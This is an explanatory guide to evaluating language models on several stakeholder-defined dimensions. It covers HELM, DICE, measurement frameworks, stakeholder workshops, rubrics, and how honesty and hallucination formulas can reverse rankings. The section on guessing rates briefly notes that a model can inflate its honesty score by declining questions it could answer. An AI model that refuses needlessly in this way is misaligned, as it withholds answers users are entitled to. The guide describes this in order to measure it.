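# How to evaluate language models on several dimensions that matter to stakeholders: procedures, costs and standards

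## What a multi-dimensional evaluation is and how a concern becomes a number

A language model is a program that takes in text and generates text. Most organisations that use one choose it from the many on the market rather than building their own, so they need evidence about how each candidate will behave in their own work. A multi-dimensional evaluation provides this evidence by separately scoring several aspects of a model, called dimensions, such as whether it follows instructions, how readily it answers "I don't know" and what it costs to run. The concerns behind the dimensions come from stakeholders, who include the people who choose, run or use the model, the people it affects, and experts in the work it does.

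### Why one score does not settle the choice

Suppose a secondary school is choosing between three models, A, B and C, for a teaching assistant that will write questions, plan lessons and mark pupils' work. The school and its results are invented for illustration, and the example expands on a case that Shrivastava and Aoyagui (2025) sketch in *DICE*. The teachers want the model to apply their marking scheme even where it would have marked differently (adherence). They also want feedback and lesson plans that fit the way the school teaches (pedagogical alignment), and they want the model to say when it does not know something (epistemic honesty). The budget holder wants to know the price and the waiting time (efficiency). The chosen model's deployment setting is the users, tasks, rules and surroundings it will work with, which here means a particular staff with its own syllabus, pupils and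 budget.

The cheapest way to choose a model is to look up a ranking. Rankings rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases, called items, with a method of scoring the answers. One prominent ranking is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models from many developers. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index, which combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science, and a general category covering factual recall and hard academic questions. Half the score therefore comes from programming and science, and none of the evaluations concerns teaching or marking. Admitting ignorance counts for 5% of the total, so a model that guessed wrongly at every question it could not answer would score only five points in a hundred lower on this measure than a model that never did so.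 The firm warns that the index may not apply directly to every use.

Those five points can hide differences that matter to a teacher. The index includes Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge that separately reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model, with 79% at its highest setting, but Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Fable's net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals, is 67. If that is simply the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it failed to get right. A school might still prefer Fable because it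 answers more questions correctly. A low hallucination rate is not enough to recommend a model, since the next lowest, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model judging by its name.

Models with the same general score can also differ widely in cost. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 on the index at about 15% of the cost per task (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Astra therefore cost more than six times as much, at least on the index's own tasks.

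There is some direct evidence that teaching is a separate ability. *TeachBench* (2026) had models teach simulated students over several turns, using material from the Gaokao, China's university entrance examination, and scored the models by how much the students improved. It found that teaching ability was distinct from the ability to solve the problems. *CSTutorBench* (2026) tested small models as tutors for block-based programming, in which beginners assemble programs from ready-made blocks. A model specialised in code, one of the largest in the sample, scored 52%, while two general-purpose models from the same family scored 78% and 79%. The first study used simulated students and the second tested small models in one part of one subject, so the school cannot use these results to rank A, B and C. They do suggest that it should not rely on a leaderboard for that ranking.

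A general score is still useful. A school that wants one model for every subject has reason to prefer a broadly capable one, as Shrivastava and Aoyagui accept, and a ranking can shorten a long list of candidates. The school then needs a profile of each model that shows its score on every dimension separately. It can use these profiles to set a floor, meaning a minimum score on one dimension that strength elsewhere cannot offset, and to debate how much weight the other dimensions deserve.

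### From HELM to DICE

In November 2022, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced HELM, a comparison of 30 models from 12 organisations. It defined 16 core scenarios, each a task in a particular domain and language, and seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Liang and colleagues calculated that before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent models had none in common. They measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations of scenario and metric. They used the same scenarios for the different metrics so that trade-offs would be visible and qualities other than accuracy would no longer be an afterthought.

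Accuracy, robustness and fairness correlated strongly across the scenarios, which suggests that one score might often stand in for all three. But there were exceptions that anyone choosing a model on accuracy alone would have missed. On a test of questions about stories, TNLG v2 was the third most accurate model, at 72.6%, yet its score fell to 38.9% under perturbations of the text, such as typing errors.

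A year later, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) called the original HELM "quite heavyweight" and released *HELM Lite*, a slimmer version that tests only capabilities. They dropped the robustness and fairness tests because the results tracked accuracy so closely, and calibration because many newer models did not expose the probabilities needed to compute it. The best model still varied from scenario to scenario. HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* rules out new evaluations on its leaderboards from June 1, 2026, though volunteers keep the software running.

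HELM recognizes that the importance of each metric depends on the situation and on the values of the person judging, but it evaluates models in general, with the same generic prompts for all, because a fair comparison between models requires it. The school needs to know which model will mark its pupils' work acceptably, not which is best under standard conditions.

DICE (Dimensional and Contextual Evaluation) starts from that second problem. In this April 2025 position paper, Shrivastava and Aoyagui argue that organisations should judge models on narrow, well-defined dimensions. Five of these, which they call context-agnostic, would apply to all uses, and the others would be set with the stakeholders of each use.

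Faithfulness is whether a model does what the user told it to do without distorting information. A teacher who asks for ten multiple-choice questions should get ten, in that format. Coherence is whether the output makes sense, including its grammar, logical consistency and relevance. Robustness is whether the output stays consistent when a request is reworded without changing its meaning. Two teachers who phrase the same marking request differently should get the same mark for the same essay. This definition excludes resistance to deliberate attack. Epistemic honesty is whether a model reliably acknowledges gaps in its knowledge. A model can also err by being too hesitant, and one that hesitates over everything is of no practical use. Efficiency covers the money and time a model requires, including for any further training.

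A "context-agnostic" dimension is relevant in every context, but how much of it people want varies. For example, a novelist may welcome different answers to the same prompt, but a hospital will not.

There is no fixed list of context-specific dimensions. For a school, Shrivastava and Aoyagui suggest four: accuracy on general high-school knowledge, pedagogical alignment, adherence to the teacher's documents (such as a marking scheme that rewards understanding and ignores grammar), and explainability, which lets a teacher see why the model gave a particular mark. Their other example is a psychiatrist who wants a model to conduct preliminary assessments. The dimensions there are very different and include preventing harm, not flattering a patient's delusions, and letting a human interrupt the conversation at any time.

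Some familiar headings were deliberately left out of the common five. Accuracy is excluded because many tasks, from brainstorming to subjective judgements, have no agreed right answer. Calibration is excluded for the same reason, since measuring it requires counting how often a model is right. "Helpful, honest and harmless", a widely used summary of what developers want from a model, is too coarse to score. Shrivastava and Aoyagui think bias and fairness matter but mean different things in different places, so they would have each organisation define something narrower, such as a gap in performance between demographic groups. The school might check whether the model gives the same argument a lower mark when a pupil writes in a second language.

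The distinction is not perfectly clear. Epistemic honesty also presupposes facts that a model may not know, so the argument for excluding calibration seems to apply to epistemic honesty too. Leaving fairness to each organisation also creates the risk that some will not measure it because they do not think of it.

Shrivastava and Aoyagui propose this scheme but do not test it. They call the paper a "precursor" to an empirical study, in which they plan to compare the method's rankings with those of human experts. They also do not say how to measure each dimension. They expect several difficulties. Suitable data are scarce in specialised fields, and no public dataset contains this school's marking schemes and its pupils' typical mistakes. Uses change, so the school will need new items if it begins with marking and later lets pupils question the model directly. Dimensions can conflict, as when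 a marking scheme allows one line of comment per answer but the school's teaching philosophy calls for a conversation. Stakeholders can also disagree for good reasons, as when the teacher wants careful feedback and the bursar wants a small bill.

A later scheme, *From Performance to Purpose* (Levinson and Feldman, 2026), sorts a model's qualities into performance, interaction, operations and governance. It brings accuracy back, under performance, and its governance category includes matters that DICE's five do not cover, such as the privacy of the data that users enter. That privacy would matter to a school that handles children's work. The scheme is also a taxonomy, with a web tool that links its components to existing metrics.

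### Four levels between a concern and a number

A list of dimensions doesn't specify how to score a model on them. To get from a name to a score, *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework from the social sciences, where researchers have spent decades measuring things that nobody can observe directly, such as democracy and ideology. The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published the framework in 2001 because they were concerned that their colleagues paid too little attention to whether their measures captured what they claimed to measure.

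The framework has four levels. The first is the background concept, the loose set of all the meanings people attach to a term. The second is the systematized concept, or working definition, which states explicitly what the term will cover and exclude for the purpose at hand. The third is the instrument, the procedure that turns an answer into a score, and the fourth is the measurements, the scores themselves. Pedagogical alignment can illustrate how to get from the first level to the last.

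As a background concept, "pedagogical alignment" means roughly that a model teaches the way good teachers at the school teach. A school that says only this could mean many things, and existing tests of teaching measure quite different ones. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) used multiple-choice questions from Chilean teacher examinations, which test what a model knows about teaching but not, for example, whether it can motivate a pupil. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026) used 354 tasks covering professional judgement, tutoring over several turns, and teaching jobs completed in a school's software. Leading models generally managed the first but fell short of professional standards on the other two. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) broke the quality of a tutor's reply into four parts. GPT-4, now an old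 model, was strong at identifying and locating a pupil's mistake but weaker at giving the pupil something to do next, which was also where the human expert's advantage was greatest.

So the school has to define "pedagogically aligned" more narrowly. Suppose it believes that pupils learn by building on what they already think, and a pupil has written that a tree gets its material from the soil, through its roots. One model replies that this is wrong and that most of the material comes from carbon dioxide in the air. Another replies that roots do take in water and minerals, and asks what would happen to the soil in a pot if the tree were made of it. Both replies are accurate, but only the second fits the school's belief. Its working definition might therefore be that feedback on a mistaken answer is pedagogically aligned if it picks out something usable in the pupil's reasoning and leads from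 there to the correct explanation. The school should also state what the definition excludes. Factual accuracy and obedience to the marking scheme belong to other dimensions, and the school would count them twice if it also scored them here.

The definition contains two things that a reader can look for in a piece of feedback. Each becomes a criterion, a single statement that an answer either meets or does not meet. A list of criteria, often with points attached, is a rubric, which scorers use here to grade the model rather than the pupil. A rubric is one of several kinds of instrument. The instrument also includes the people who apply the rubric, the instructions and examples they receive, and the rule for adding up their verdicts. The scoring may be done by teachers or by a model judge, which is another language model.

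Measurements come from applying the instrument to actual answers, and their meaning depends on which answers are chosen. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) offers a template, which is to measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population. For the school, the amount might be the share of feedback that meets both criteria. The concept is pedagogical alignment as just defined, the instances are the model's comments on a sample of short answers, and the population is all the short answers its pupils write in a year. If the sample came only from the top set, the number would describe feedback to strong pupils, however good the rubric.

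Wallach and colleagues add a process they call interrogation, which works back up the levels to check whether the scores measure the dimension they are named after. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of that dimension. One early warning is low agreement, meaning that two scorers often reach different verdicts on the same answer. The scoring may be careless, or the phrase "something usable in the pupil's reasoning" may never have been clear, in which case the definition needs fixing.

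The framework's most practical consequence is that people can take part without knowing how software scores text. Whether feedback should stop at a hint or go on to give the full explanation is a question about teaching, so a head of department, a special-needs teacher and a parent can all argue about it. If the definition exists only in a judge's instructions or a scoring script, few of them will find that choice. Wallach and colleagues illustrate this with an evaluation of text that demeans social groups. Their working definition lists linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Someone with a disability could read that list and object that it omits calling disabled people "inspirational". It would be much harder to make that objection about a trained classifier.

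In machine learning, they argue, developers usually go straight from the background concept to the instrument. For two well-known stereotyping benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, paid annotators worked from a broad definition and had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. Annotators can disagree about this, and the resulting score mixes their different judgements.

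Stakeholders still have a role after they write the definition. Wallach and colleagues concede that cost and feasibility often force changes to it once work on the instrument begins. If the school cannot afford to have teachers read whole conversations, it may have to define alignment by single comments, and it should tell the people who argued for the original wording. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not help decide what to measure or what to do with the result.

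## Choosing the stakeholders and finding out what they want measured

The school's four concerns so far came from its teachers and its budget holder. Pupils, parents or the exams office might have named others, so the school first has to decide whom to ask. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) likewise makes identifying stakeholders and the goals of the deployment the first of its four stages. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) sets out six stages for translating stakeholders' concerns into metrics. But *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) notes that there is little guidance on how far to involve stakeholders in defining what is measured.

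A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the decision that the evaluation will inform, and list the people who will make it, run the model, use it or feel its effects, starting with those it could harm most.
2. Interview a few people in each role to collect their concerns.
3. Show small groups some real outputs and ask what is good or bad about each.
4. Turn their remarks into criteria, and keep a record of the points on which they disagreed.
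5. Take the draft to experts and back to the people who contributed, and ask what is missing.

These steps come from the studies described below, none of which followed all five.

### Who can inform which decision

Stakeholders can help decide what to measure, what counts as good, and how much each dimension matters, but few people are equally well placed to help with all three.

| Role | At the school | Where their view counts most |
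|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Head teacher, bursar | How much each dimension matters, given the budget |
| Operator | IT staff, exams office | What to measure, especially failures that would break a rule or stop the work |
| User | Teachers | What to measure, and what counts as good in daily use |
| Affected person | Pupils, parents | What to measure, and how much a given harm matters |
| Domain expert | Heads of department, special-needs teacher | What counts as good |

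One person can have several roles. A teacher is a user and usually an expert, and pupils would become users if the school later let them question the model directly. The exams office is easy to forget because it will rarely use the model, but it is responsible for any mark that counts towards a qualification. It may want to know whether a teacher can reconstruct, months later, how an essay got its mark.

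The list of stakeholders also depends on the decision the evaluation will inform. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) repeat a distinction between four purposes of evaluation: guiding a model's development, selecting a model for a particular use, judging whether a system is ready to deploy, and research. The school is selecting a model, so the developer's engineers matter less than they would in an evaluation meant to improve the model. Branford and Kraft also count the people who write and label test cases as stakeholders, because many of them work for low and unstable pay.

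*Reality Check* (2025) cites a workbook by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, that begins with the groups an AI system is most likely to harm. At the school, these might be pupils who write in a second language or have special needs that affect their writing. These pupils are also the least likely to sit on a committee that buys software.

In *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)*, Kahn and Kohli (2024) argue that an evaluation of social impact needs both experiential experts and domain experts. A pupil, as an experiential expert, can report that a comment was discouraging or that she could not tell what to do next, but she may need a domain expert to judge whether the comment's chemistry was right.

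### Ways of asking

Interviews suit people who know a lot and have little time. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes Samiksha, a test of how well language models answer health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Microsoft Research India carried it out with Karya, which organises paid data work, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public involvement in AI. The team began by interviewing five Indian civil society organisations working in health, four of which had already deployed a chatbot. They had planned to collect sample questions with ideal answers, but soon switched to open conversation. This brought out a problem that a fixed list of questions might have missed: one organisation's chatbot had failed to catch on because health workers preferred to ask a colleague or search the web.

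The organisations disagreed about what made a good answer. One favoured reassurance, even if slightly optimistic, while another wanted complete facts with references. They also reported that community health workers liked short answers and that patients and carers liked longer, more comforting ones. Hamna and colleagues reduced all this to four criteria that would fit almost any chatbot: clarity, helpfulness, accuracy, and completeness without excess length. The organisations had also asked for answers that begin by seeking missing details and that take account of a user's family and social circumstances. None of the four criteria covers either request, partly because the test used single questions and answers rather than conversations. The last criterion also leaves the disagreement about length unresolved, since a nurse and a patient could apply it to the same answer and reach opposite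 results.

Fifteen paid data workers then wrote 810 questions from their own lives, such as whether a friend was right that wearing jeans at night makes women less fertile. Twelve of them joined a group of 23 who scored the models' answers. The scorers felt confident about clarity, relevance and conciseness but found accuracy hard to judge, even though the instructions asked only for a general impression. Hamna and colleagues concluded that experts need a separate rubric for accuracy and safety. The school could likewise have pupils judge whether feedback is clear and teachers judge whether it is correct.

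A survey reaches more people than interviews and lets them answer without a confident colleague in the room. However, researchers have to interpret the answers without being able to ask respondents what they meant. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), members of the public read a story about harm from AI in the media and suggested who could prevent it and how. The researchers then standardised the answers, merged duplicates and set aside suggestions that were not policies, such as families holding interventions for people addicted to AI content. That suited a study of policy, but editing a school's survey answers in the same way could remove an unusual concern. A survey is more useful for finding out how many people share a concern already raised in interviews.

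Open submission lets anyone send in a concern or a test case. This helps because a few testers cannot foresee everything that many users will try. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Assessing Large Language Models* makes this argument in calling for many more kinds of people to set the agenda. But contributors choose themselves, so a form on the school's website might collect twenty messages from parents who already dislike the idea of AI marking and none from those who have no time to write. Open submission may work best after the model is in use, as a way to hear about problems that nobody expected.

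Panels of experts are good at checking a list somebody else has drafted. MedHELM, a medical counterpart to HELM, is based on a taxonomy of tasks that clinicians might give a model. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked 29 clinicians to review a draft with five categories, 21 subcategories and 98 tasks. When the clinicians sorted the subcategories into the categories, 96.7% of their choices matched the draft. They rated its coverage of tasks 4.21 out of 5 on average and left 107 comments. The researchers then expanded the taxonomy to 22 subcategories and 121 tasks.

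The sorting exercise shows that clinicians understood the headings. It is weaker evidence that the headings were the right ones, since a clinician can put a task under the right heading and still think it's unimportant. The comments did more to improve the list, which grew by 23 tasks. But all the reviewers were clinicians, even though one of the five categories is patient communication and education. Patients might have suggested tasks that clinicians don't think of as part of the job.

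Workshops built around real outputs take more preparation, but they help people who would struggle to define good feedback in the abstract. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine people used a tool that proposed criteria for judging a model's work on 100 tweets. They typically rejected some of the criteria and added one or two of their own. Two chose to grade some outputs before seeing any criteria.

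### From remarks to a rubric

Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how such reactions can become a rubric in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*. They wanted to measure the "cultural appropriateness" of AI-generated images, roughly whether an image shows an object in a way that respects the knowledge and values of the people whose culture the object belongs to.

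The researchers worked with 27 people from three communities: ten blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. The research team included members of each community, who helped choose two objects for each. The British participants discussed the guide cane and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing notes in braille. Those from Tamil Nadu discussed the Pallanguzhi, a board game, and the Mridangam, a drum. Those from Kerala discussed the Kasavu saree, which is off-white with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, a racing boat. Participants received £75 in the UK and 500 rupees, or about £5, in India.

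The online workshops lasted about an hour. A facilitator presented a mix of generated images and real photographs one at a time, up to ten for each assistive device and 16 for each Indian object. The facilitator read out a description for the blind and low-vision participants, who each brought a partner, usually sighted. For each image, the facilitator asked whether it could be shown to the public to represent the object, and why. Some of the photographs were deliberately borderline. Participants then listed what a good depiction must include and discussed how much variation they would accept.

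Johnson and colleagues sorted the remarks into visible features and the reasons people gave for caring about them. They turned the features into yes/no criteria and used the reasons as themes for grouping those criteria. Each rubric kept the five to ten features that participants agreed were essential, and an image had to meet every criterion to count as appropriate.

The guide-cane rubric has seven criteria under two themes. The first is that a blind person must be able to use the cane. It must be shaped like a long stick of about five feet, with white sections and a tip at the bottom, and it must not be deformed or have a curved handle. The second is that viewers should not confuse the cane with objects used mainly by sighted people, which rules out wooden walking sticks and candy-cane stripes. Keeping these reasons with the criteria helps scorers judge cases the rubric does not cover.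 For example, it does not mention metal walking sticks, but a scorer who knows why wooden ones are ruled out can see that metal ones have the same problem.

For comparison, Johnson and colleagues asked GPT-4o, now an old model, to write rubrics for the same objects. Its rubric for the saree overlapped substantially with the participants' version. Its rubric for the braille notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which is useless to a blind reader and not typical of the device. Its rubric for the drum left out the black circular membrane that gives the instrument its tone. A newer model might avoid these mistakes, but an organisation would have to ask people as well as the model to find out.

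Participants also supplied preferences, which facts alone could not have determined. Braille notetakers come with either a standard or a braille keyboard. The blind participants consistently preferred to see a braille one, because it emphasises tactile culture and supports their campaign for investment in accessible technology. Yet the final rubric accepts both keyboards, and a yes/no criterion cannot record that one is acceptable but less preferred.

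When a researcher applied the rubrics by hand to the workshop images, the result matched the majority of participants on over 80% of them. This is less impressive than it sounds because, as Johnson and colleagues point out, the same verdicts had shaped the rubrics. It shows that the rubrics summarise what these people said, but a proper test would need new images and new verdicts. The majority also conceals a good deal, since participants disagreed with one another on 33% of the images. (How well a model judge applied the rubrics to new images is a matter for the section on scoring.)

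### What to do with disagreement

Participants disagreed about whether a cane with red reflective tape was a proper guide cane. Johnson and colleagues left the tape out of the rubric, as they did with every highly contested criterion. An image had to meet all the criteria, so a criterion about the tape would have failed images that some participants considered correct. But an image of a red-taped cane can now pass without any sign that people objected, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that dropping contested points can reproduce the dominant view. They suggest further discussion with participants, or measures that allow more than one right answer.

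The school faces the same choice over whether feedback should give only a hint or the full explanation. If its teachers disagree and the school leaves the question out of the evaluation, two models that differ mainly in this could get the same score. The school could instead report the share of comments that give the full explanation, without calling a high share good or bad. Each department could then judge that figure by its own view of teaching.

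### The same approach with text

This procedure can also be used with text, since it requires outputs that people can react to and features that a scorer can check. A model's comment on a pupil's answer meets both requirements. The main difference is reading time. People can discuss 16 images in an hour but not 16 lesson plans, so a workshop on text should use short comments or send longer documents in advance.

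*Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement* (Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops that tested an expert-written definition of "erasure" in text. The term means speech that disempowers social groups by glossing over differences that matter, for example by treating two peoples as the same or by denying that a group has suffered. The workshops consisted of six two-hour sessions in New York with 23 participants, who were paid $75 each. Participants described their own experiences before they heard the term, then proposed definitions and examples and sorted borderline statements. After that, they saw the experts' definition and discussed longer scenarios.

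The participants largely agreed with the experts but found gaps. One was the failure to credit a group for its cultural contributions. Another concerned patterns across many outputs. There is nothing wrong with a model writing one love story about a man and a woman, but one participant said that making the same assumption a hundred times would be erasure. The school's worry about pupils who write in a second language is also about a pattern, since each mark might be defensible on its own even if their marks are too low on average. The school needs to record it that way because scorers who look at one comment at a time would miss the problem.

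Participants also failed to think of some items on the experts' list, such as speech that advocates excluding a group, though they recognised these when shown them. An organisation therefore needs experts to add what people don't mention. When participants were shown a finished list, they tended to say that it looked reasonable, so Nguyen and colleagues advise facilitators to hold the definition back at first, encourage disagreement and ask directly what is missing. They recommend at least three activities: describing experiences, sorting borderline examples and reviewing the draft.

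### Letting affected people write the criteria

In Samiksha and in the workshops on images and on erasure, researchers decided what went into the criteria or the definition. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) let people without AI training make more of these decisions. The study used a simple statistical model that rates loan applicants, rather than a language model. Each of the 18 participants spent about 95 minutes and received a $20 voucher. Participants first explained in their own words what fairness meant to them, then learned about eight standard fairness metrics, and finally built measurable criteria with a purpose-made tool and a researcher's help. They also set their own limits on how much unfairness to accept, mostly between 0% and 20%. Thirteen of them ranked their criteria or decided how many a model had to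 pass.

They produced 47 criteria. Only 15 used a standard metric unchanged, and 13 of those applied it to characteristics that the law does not protect, such as doing unskilled work. Another eight combined several standard metrics, and six were new ways to compare outcomes. The remaining 18 concerned the process, such as a rule that the model must not use an applicant's gender. One participant wanted to protect applicants over 65 as well as those under 25, whereas experts who use this dataset typically protect only the young.

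An expert who checked only the usual protected groups would have missed most of these concerns. Pupils might also ask whether the model gives lower marks to short answers than to long ones that make the same points. But the study was small and recruited participants through one university. They had also seen the standard metrics before they built anything, which may have influenced them. Rules about process are harder to apply to a language model. Luo and colleagues could see how much weight their loan model gave to gender. A school can't do that with a chatbot, but it can change the name on an essay and see whether the mark changes.

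### Is participation worth the trouble?

Critics have called participation of this kind token, unrepresentative and too slow.

The charge of tokenism is partly fair. Johnson and colleagues describe their own workshops as consultation because participants came once and the researchers kept control of the result. They warn that consultation can become exploitative if researchers misuse the results or pay people too little. The five organisations behind Samiksha received no payment, though Hamna and colleagues plan to change that as the project grows. *Reality Check* contrasts consultation with co-creation, in which stakeholders take an active part in design and deployment. Nguyen and colleagues reply that giving people more authority also takes more of their time, and that comments on a definition can improve it even if the commenters don't control it. The school could at least tell people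 what happened to each concern they raised, including why any concern did not become a dimension.

The samples are unrepresentative. In New York, 17 of the 23 participants were aged 25 to 34, and the group leaned liberal on a politically contested subject. The people who wrote Samiksha's questions, which included the care of older relatives as a topic, were all between 19 and 36 and regularly used chatbots, and all but one had studied beyond school. Johnson and colleagues answer that they treat participants as experts on their own experience rather than as delegates for a community. That justifies using an unrepresentative sample to decide what to measure, since a single blind person can point out that a visual display is no use. But the school would need a survey to find out how much something matters to most people. Leaving participants out doesn't make an evaluation neutral either. Branford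 and Kraft cite an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, which found that the popular ones came mostly from elite Western institutions and that several over-represented men and Western places.

Speed is a serious problem for companies that build models. Johnson and colleagues concede that a developer cannot hold workshops like theirs for thousands of communities. Nguyen and colleagues propose having stakeholders participate mainly in defining what is measured, after which software can apply the resulting instrument to any number of outputs. Johnson and colleagues also suggest letting a language model draft the rubric and holding a full workshop only if community members find serious faults in it. However, the draft may steer them. In Samiksha, a sample question about snakebite prompted several about rat bites, and the New Yorkers were inclined to approve whatever definition they saw.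 A school needs such shortcuts much less, because its teachers and pupils are all in one place.

The fastest option is to simulate the stakeholders. In *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025), Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues had GPT-4o list the stakeholders for three uses of AI, then used language models to predict which risks each stakeholder would recognise. At least two of the eight or nine simulated stakeholders disagreed on 66% of the risks in fraud detection, 56% in self-driving vehicles and 21% in medical diagnosis. Yadav and colleagues did not compare the predictions with the views of real fraud analysts or patients, so these figures measure only disagreement among the predictions. The school might still use a simulation to identify stakeholders it had forgotten to invite.

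It remains unclear whether involving stakeholders leads to better measurements. Nguyen and colleagues stopped before building an instrument and left that question to future work. The school could run a small test by keeping some of the models' comments out of the workshop and asking teachers who did not attend to judge them. It could then compare how well the workshop's rubric and one written by a language model predict those judgements.

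## Turning a dimension into a definition and a scoring rule

The school has a working definition of pedagogical alignment but so far only names for its other concerns. Besides what it covers and excludes, each definition should state what a scorer could see in an answer that would show it. For the school's four dimensions, it might look like this:

| Dimension | Includes | Excludes | What a scorer looks for |
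|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Applying the teacher's marking scheme, even where the model would mark differently | Whether the scheme is a good one | Marks that match the scheme point by point |
| Pedagogical alignment | Building on what the pupil wrote | Factual accuracy; obedience to the scheme | A comment that picks out a usable idea and leads from it to the correct explanation |
| Epistemic honesty | Admitting it when the model doesn't know a fact | How many facts the model knows | "I don't know", or something like it, in place of a wrong answer |
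| Efficiency | Price and waiting time | The quality of the work | Cost and seconds for a standard batch of marking |

The last column is usually the hardest to fill in. In *ClinAlign* (2026), a language model drafted criteria for answers to medical questions, and doctors then revised them. The instructions required every criterion to describe an observable behaviour that is easy to verify from the text. "Restates a correct part of the pupil's answer" would meet that requirement, but "Understands the pupil's difficulty" would not, because readers cannot observe understanding in a comment.

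A vague idea, such as sounding as certain as the evidence allows, can be scored by specifying the wording it requires. In *EvidenceAgentBench*, Gumus (2026) tested AI agents that search the medical literature, using questions that recent systematic reviews had already answered. The reviews rate how certain their evidence is, and Gumus matched each rating to a form of words. High certainty calls for a plain statement, moderate certainty for "probably" or "likely", low certainty for "may" or "might", and very low certainty for "very uncertain". The four agents lost this point in 19% to 33% of attempts, more often than any other point, and 78% of those answers were worded too strongly. An answer that conveys doubt in some other way could also lose the point.

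A definition also has to specify how to combine the observations, as Wallach and colleagues point out. In their evaluation of demeaning text, scorers count every occurrence of a demeaning pattern, so a text with four scores twice as high as a text with two. Adding up occurrences would make little sense for pedagogical alignment, because a comment that builds on two of the pupil's ideas isn't twice as good as a comment that builds on one. The school would do better to pass or fail each comment.

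### How a formula can reverse a ranking

Scoring some dimensions requires only counting, but the choice of what to count can decide which model scores higher. Suppose the school puts 100 factual questions from its syllabus to models A and B and lets them decline to answer. These results, like the school's other figures, are illustrative.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 75 |
| Wrong | 10 | 10 |
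| Declined | 40 | 15 |
| Guessing rate | 20% | 40% |
| Honesty score | 80 | 60 |
| Right minus wrong | 40 | 65 |

The guessing rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and declined questions. It measures how often a model answered wrongly instead of declining. For A this is 10 out of 50, or 20%, and for B it is 10 out of 25, or 40%. Subtracting each rate from 100 gives honesty scores of 80 for A and 60 for B. A scores 20 points higher even though both models gave 10 wrong answers per 100 questions and so would mislead a teacher equally often. B also gave 25 more right answers.

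The guessing rate is nearly the same as the "hallucination rate" that Artificial Analysis publishes, which also counts partly right answers in the denominator. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported that rate but used the Omniscience Index as its main measure. The index is right answers minus wrong answers, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100. A scores 40 and B scores 65, which reverses their order. A heavier penalty would not restore A's lead, because both models gave the same number of wrong answers.

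The two measures suit different decisions. The index measures how useful a model was on the syllabus test, where B's wider knowledge made up for its higher guessing rate. The guessing rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, which matters more if the real questions will be harder than the test. Suppose a teacher asks 100 questions about local history and neither model knows any of the answers. If the guessing rates stay the same, A will give 20 wrong answers and B will give 40.

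A model can also do well on either measure by declining too often. If it declined every question, its honesty score would be a perfect 100. Its index would be 0, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested. Like LFM3-1.7B, MiniCPM5-1B is apparently very small and has a low hallucination rate. Its rate of 1% was the lowest in a snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results from around September 2026. To check whether model A declines too often, the school could ask it the 40 declined questions again and require answers. If A got many of them right, its high honesty score would partly reflect needless caution.

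A label such as "hallucination rate" can refer to different formulas. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's rate at maximum effort was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI's launch post gave Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% later that day. Different questions or a different denominator could produce such a gap between the two sources. For example, Model A's 10 wrong answers are 20% of the 50 questions it failed to get right but 10% of all 100 questions.

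The instructions matter too. Jackson and colleagues told the models that declining was better than answering wrongly, and gave them no search tools. A teacher is unlikely to type that warning before each question, so the school should run its test with the instructions and tools its staff will use. It can then keep the honesty score, which fits its working definition, and report wrong answers per 100 beside it.

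### Text-similarity metrics

Counting correct answers works when each answer is either right or wrong. For longer text, the cheapest method is a metric that compares one text with another. BLEU, developed for machine translation, measures how many short sequences of words two texts share. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words in context, so it can treat "the plant takes in carbon dioxide" and "CO2 enters through the leaves" as similar.

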